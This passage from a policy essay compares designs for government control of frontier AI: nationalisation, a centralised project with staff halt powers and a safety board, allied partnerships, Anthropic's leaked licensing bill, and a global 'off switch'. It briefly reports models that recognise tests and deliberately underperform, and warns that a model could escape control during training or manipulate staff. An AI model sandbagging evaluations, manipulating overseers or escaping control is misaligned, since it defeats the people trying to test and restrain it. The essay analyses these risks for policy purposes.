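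Amodei has an obvious interest in an arrangement that leaves his company with a share of the power, and he had spent much of the year in court against the government. Still, he and Aschenbrenner both trust the courts to restrain a powerful government. In August Amodei rejected the claim that regulation must concentrate power, and gave the courts as an example of an institution that spreads it (Fortune, 2026). The two men disagree about whether the courts could still restrain the government if it owned the AI.

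### How much power would companies have anyway?

Whether a merger would concentrate power depends on what would happen without one. If one company were going to pull far ahead of the rest, the choice would be between an unelected chief executive and an elected president, and Aschenbrenner's argument would be much stronger. Some critics think Anthropic expects this. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point" (Fortune, 2026). This is hearsay from a critic, but both sides take seriously the possibility that one company could pull far ahead.

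Hadshar and Davidson think a government could prevent a single developer from dominating AI. If AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both still make money, so rising costs wouldn't necessarily leave only one developer. A government could also require the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. It could go further and make the leader sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the computation of its best one, after adjusting for better algorithms. These measures would limit the leader's advantage, though selling weights would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

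A simple calculation can combine the two sides' assumptions. Suppose the head of a national project and the head of each company have the same small chance, q, of trying to seize power. If an attempt by the head of the project succeeds with probability s, the risk from the project is qs. If there are n companies and each attempt succeeds with probability r, the risk from the companies is roughly nqr. Several companies are then safer than one project only if r is less than s/n. For example, if institutions would stop half of all attempts by a project's leader, four companies are safer only if the other companies and the state would stop more than seven out of eight attempts by a company's leader.

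Hadshar and Davidson would expect r to be very low, because an ambitious company would face competitors with similar AI as well as the government. Aschenbrenner would expect s to be low, because the constitution has held so far. The calculation leaves out the risk that a president seizes power using AI that the companies still own. This risk makes having several companies less safe than the formula implies, and the Pentagon dispute suggests it is real.

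The quality of the government matters whether it regulates AI companies or runs its own project, since only a competent government could regulate several companies well. But a bad government could do more damage with its own project. Aschenbrenner says that the country needs a project regardless of the administration, which is hard to accept for people who distrust the current one. People who trust it also have to consider its successors, because a project built under one president would pass to the next.

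People who accept all of this can still disagree about a merger if they fear other dangers more. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for a project that was in a position to stop. That trade would be reasonable only if the project's leaders were willing to stop.

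## Which forms of government control could avoid the failures of the past?

A government can choose rules that make it easier for the leaders of an AI project to stop when they should, though nobody can guarantee that they will. It cannot simply copy the rules that worked for submarines and reactors, because AI research differs from earlier technologies in ways that weaken some of the historical lessons.

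### How AI differs from bombs and rockets

When the US Army took charge of the atomic bomb in 1942, it had no leading company to displace. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that frontier laboratories now have most of the ability to develop new models and most of the insight into their strengths and weaknesses. The Manhattan Project shows that a state can assemble a new team quickly, but it is weak evidence that a state can take over several working companies and keep them working. The same difference weakens the charge that a national AI project would start a race, because companies were racing to build powerful AI before any government tried to join them. A national project could still speed up that race.

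AI companies also sell their product to the public. Millions of customers can find faults in a released model, whereas the Soviet weapons ministry could hide the Leningrad reactor accident from almost everyone. But a model can do harm before any customer sees it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model could escape during training or internal use, or speed up AI research so much that people could no longer monitor the work. The past lessons about concealment still apply fully to models at that stage.

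A model is much easier to copy than a bomb, which makes theft more damaging and accidents harder to learn from. Engineers corrected the Soyuz parachute, the Apollo hatch and the Navy's pipe joints after people had died, and each disaster was over by the time investigators arrived. But an escaped model could keep running on computers that its developers cannot reach.

There is also no agreed test of when a model is safe. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, American regulators require the designer of a nuclear reactor to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a frontier model, and some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly to hide what they can do. This weakens the most encouraging precedent, the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, because its independent inspectors knew what a sound pipe joint looked like.

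Having fewer suppliers makes advanced AI chips easier to control than nuclear goods. At many steps in the chip supply chain, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each of the nuclear goods that governments restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

### Could a government take over a laboratory?

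The most detailed argument that a takeover would be self-defeating is *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of such a company. The essay examines what the government would have after the takeover. It sets aside the legal obstacles because a government that cares enough can change the law.

The essay's premise is that a frontier laboratory, unlike a steel mill, has no established procedure to follow. Experiments succeed or fail for reasons nobody fully understands, and much depends on the judgement of a few researchers. Many of them are rich, care about the company's mission, and can move to a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Meta hired leading researchers for tens of millions of dollars each but had still not caught up when the essay appeared.

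The essay then describes a hypothetical scenario in which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gets worse. The government first forces the company to hand over an existing model, which competitors overtake within three months. The government then demands the newest model, but that model refuses certain military tasks, so the government compels the company to retrain it. The staff obey, but slowly, and several senior people leave. Investors notice the political risk, and the company struggles to pay for the chips it has ordered. The government rescues it in return for seats on the board, and brings in security clearances and extra reporting. Work slows further, customers go elsewhere, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

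This is a thought experiment, and its ending depends on every step happening. The real Anthropic lost its federal business in February 2026 and its two best models for nineteen days in June, yet in November it was still preparing to train a new frontier model. That was a mild test, since nobody forced its researchers to build anything. Most worryingly, alignment researchers would leave first in the essay's scenario, because they would object most to the retraining. A takeover meant to make AI safer could therefore begin by losing the people best able to find its faults.

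The argument may not hold for long. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard concedes that a laboratory run by fifteen executives would be much easier to control than one that depended on 200 irreplaceable researchers. A government might only have to wait for that automation, but it would then take over a laboratory with hardly any employees left who could refuse an improper order.

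Belfield also thinks nationalisation is very unlikely, partly because of the cost, the lawsuits, and the American government's lack of practice in recent decades at running large industries. Strict security would also drive some staff away. Staff at many secret sites work in small windowless rooms without their phones, and need permission to travel to foreign conferences.

A government could try to avoid the purchase. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let the president direct so many chips to a national project that no company could train a frontier model outside it. Lawyers disagree about whether the president could do this without Congress. Redirecting chips would also not bring the researchers into the project.

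### A centralised project with brakes

Hastings-Woodhouse explains how to make a centralised US project less dangerous, without saying whether the United States should have one. Her most striking proposal is that any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it within the hour, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota similarly lets any worker on its production line stop it. A saboteur could misuse the power to halt training, but could not stop the work for long without convincing someone else.

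Above the staff would be a board of civilian technical experts, to which Congress would give the power to refuse. The project would have to satisfy the board at four points:

- before the main training run
- after it
- before staff use the model in their own work
- whenever the model gains access to new systems

Each time, the developers would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe, and more than a simple majority would have to agree. The burden of proof would be on the developers to show that the model was safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger was unsafe.

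A simple calculation shows the benefits and drawbacks the voting rule would have. Suppose the board has five members who judge independently, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong about any model.

| Votes needed | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of refusing a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 47% |

The stricter rule prevents most of the mistakes that matter, but it also blocks nearly half of the safe models. If the members think alike, perhaps because one president chose them all, the protection is weaker than these figures suggest.

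Hastings-Woodhouse takes the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons sites, as a partial model for an AI board. The president appoints the nuclear board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations but can reject them, whereas the AI board's refusals would be binding. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. As a sensible precaution against another missile gap, the office tracking Chinese progress would also be separate from the people building the models, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster.

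She accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. A president who had promised Congress a victory over China would then have a strong motive to weaken the rules or replace the board. She leaves the concentration of power out of her proposals, although she suggests preparing for an attempted coup inside the project, with emergency shutdowns or military intervention. Neither would help much if the president were the one seizing power, because the president commands the military.

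### An open programme

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a fellow at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, argue that the Manhattan Project is the wrong model for developing AGI. They expect AGI to be useful in countless fields, so the country that applies it most widely will gain the most. They reject the idea that it will be a "wonder weapon" that wins a war by existing. They argue that secret military development would make the public afraid of AGI, just as they think the link with nuclear weapons made people afraid of nuclear power. It would also turn the race into a contest of enormous construction projects, which China is very good at. By their figures, China adds power generation five times as fast as the United States.

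One proposal is a public, civilian programme like Apollo. It would pay for AI in schools, health care and cyber defence, and for local offices to help small businesses use AI. It would also fund safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect, build power stations, and present the effort to China as peaceful science.

Such openness would make hazards harder to hide. But Apollo is an odd model for avoiding a race, because it was a race with the Soviet Union, which responded with its own Moon programme. Apollo also had a political deadline and an agency that investigated itself, as the Apollo 1 fire showed. Chessen and Martell propose neither protection for engineers from deadlines nor an independent safety authority. Their programme would also leave the companies free to keep training larger models, so the pressure Aschenbrenner worries about would remain.

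### Regulation that grows into a partnership

Belfield would start with the existing companies and add government control in stages. At first, developers would have to notify the government before any training run above a set amount of computation. Later they would have to submit a safety case, and eventually they would have to wait for approval. Regulators would also set standards for protecting model weights, and could block a model's release until outside testers were satisfied. Companies that refused to cooperate could not buy large numbers of advanced chips.

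Auditors could check for secret training runs without seeing anyone's work. They would send coded queries to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, and a chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run.

Belfield suggests that, in the longer term, the United States and its allies could build frontier models together with the companies, which would keep a share of the profits. He compares this to the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and several allies. The partners would begin with one pilot model, expand if it went well, and gradually bring in the remaining private and national projects.

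He ranks this partnership against the alternatives on seven qualities, where 1 is best.

| Quality | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are the judgements of one researcher, Belfield, who says the question needs much more study. His best argument is that a president could secretly order a national project to prepare a surprise attack, but could hardly persuade half a dozen allied governments to join in without anyone finding out. China would therefore have less to fear from a joint project.

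The allies would have some bargaining power, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. Yet Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions, with allies free to object or leave. Britain kept its veto over the atomic bomb only until it needed something from the Americans. A veto built into the chips themselves might last longer. Belfield describes chips that would not begin a large training run until every partner had approved it with a cryptographic signature, but engineers would still have to develop them.

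He admits that the F-35 became notorious for delays and cost overruns. The partnership would also exclude China, and the export rules behind it would deny advanced chips to countries that did not accept inspection. China could easily see it as a larger version of the project it already feared. Once governments owned a share of the frontier models, they would be regulating their own investment, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

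### Licensing and the leaked bill

A government could regulate the companies permanently without becoming their partner. Its success would depend on who had to prove what. This became the central issue in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine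 the companies periodically, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. According to BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026), a federal judge would make the final decision, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

Critics objected that this would be weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that Congress was already considering. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made this comparison and argued that Anthropic's bill might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally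 angry". Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible but agreed to rewrite part of the bill.

The critics have a strong point about proof. The reported threshold specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely, and Thiokol's engineers could not establish how likely a failure was on the night before Challenger's launch. An official with a few alarming test results would have much the same difficulty in front of a judge. The evaluators might also feel the pressure that Thiokol felt, even if their fees did not depend on a favourable result, because the company could hire somebody else the next year.

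Anthropic also has a reason for caution, since a judge found in August that the government had illegally punished it. A high threshold and a court hearing would make such abuse harder, but they would also slow an honest official who was right about a danger.

### Preparing to halt

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the capacity to stop AI development everywhere, even if they have not decided to use it. It would include a register of where the advanced chips are, ways to monitor them, legal powers to close a project, and an agreed chain of command. Governments could then respond first to the immediate emergency, such as an escaped model, then pause work on dangerous systems for months or years, and finally agree a moratorium that could last for decades while researchers learned how to build them safely.

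The United States could pause first, and what it gave up by doing so would show China that it was serious. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country could slow down and still move faster later because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. In Parrack's view, this matters more than being a few months ahead in research, since computing power will provide a larger workforce as AI does more of the research. The argument would be weaker if China pooled its chips and the United States could not, or if export controls failed.

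An off switch would be useful even to people who think a halt is unnecessary now, but the case for it has weak points. Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, but it is a weak one because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. They admit that inspectors may struggle to verify a halt, and that verification could get harder as algorithms improve. Using the switch too late would be fatal and a false alarm would be harmful, yet they have not settled who should decide when to use it. Whoever controlled the switch could also abuse it, so they want several countries to share control.

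*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries would also be able to destroy one another's computing power if someone broke the agreement. Publishing the research would make hazards much harder to hide and would stop one company or state from getting far ahead. It would also teach the same methods to anyone who planned to cheat, so the plan depends heavily on finding hidden data centres.

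### Keeping options open

Experts disagree so much about AI that a government might reasonably refuse to commit to any of these designs. Under RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the United States would spend money now so that it could change course later. The government would invest in AI safety, learn to monitor frontier systems at home and abroad, develop ways to verify agreements, modernise its security agencies, and write plans for emergencies.

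The strategy keeps several very different options open. The United States could dominate AI and suppress its rivals, build superintelligence jointly with China, seek a verified global halt, or stop its own work and destroy foreign programmes, by force if necessary. RAND also considers building isolated settlements where some people could survive if everything else failed.

The choice would depend on questions nobody can answer yet, including how close the danger is, whether people can coexist with very powerful AI, and whether governments can restrain its development. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a related approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, in which the United States would concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

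Much of this spending would be worthwhile under almost any policy, and a government without monitoring could not enforce a halt. But options expire, because no strategy can recover a dangerous model's weights once a developer has published them. A rival also cannot know which future the United States is preparing for, and a Chinese official who read the list would probably worry most about domination. The strategy, as Clark describes it, also does not name anyone who could stop a training run.

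Clark thinks that in practice the United States is putting all its effort into speeding up AI development and none into being able to slow it down. He works at Anthropic, one of the companies developing AI.

### The designs compared

The table rates each design against five causes of past failures. The ratings are judgements about what each proposal contains, assuming officials would carry it out as written.

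| Design | Deadlines override engineers | Hazards stay hidden | The promoter polices itself | Rivals feel threatened | Power goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised project with safety features | Addressed: staff can stop a run | Partly: warnings reach leaders but not outsiders | Partly: the board can refuse, but the president appoints it | Open | Open |
| Regulation and allied partnership | Partly: approval comes before training | Partly: allies see test results | Partly: governments later regulate their own project | Partly: surprise is harder, but China is outside | Partly: allies can leave, but Washington decides |
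| Open programme like Apollo | Open | Addressed: the work is public | Open | Partly: the aims are peaceful, but it is still a race | Partly: AI spreads widely |
| Readiness for a halt | Addressed, but only during a halt | Partly: secret sites may escape inspection | Partly: outsiders could order a halt | Addressed if inspection works | Partly: several countries share the switch |
| Freedom of Action | Open | Partly: monitoring improves | Open | Depends on the strategy chosen | Open |
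| Licensing under Anthropic's draft | Open: the government must prove danger | Partly: evaluators report within 72 hours | Partly: companies can pay their evaluators | Mostly addressed: no national project | Mostly addressed: a judge decides |

Several of these safeguards would work without the design they were proposed for. Hastings-Woodhouse says a centralised project could set one threshold for pausing without giving a less careful competitor an advantage. A licence that bound every American company could do the same within the United States, and could also require each company to let its staff halt a training run. The licence would not bind China, so the United States would still need the inspections and agreements that Barnett and Scher want to prepare.

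The hardest conflict is between stopping quickly and preventing abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse's rule for her own project suggests reducing it by letting people stop on weak evidence but demanding more evidence the longer the stop lasts. A licensing law could let a regulator halt a training run for two weeks, as OpenAI did voluntarily in August 2026, but require a judge's approval to extend the halt. An official could still harass a company with repeated short halts, so the law would have to limit how often anyone could order one.
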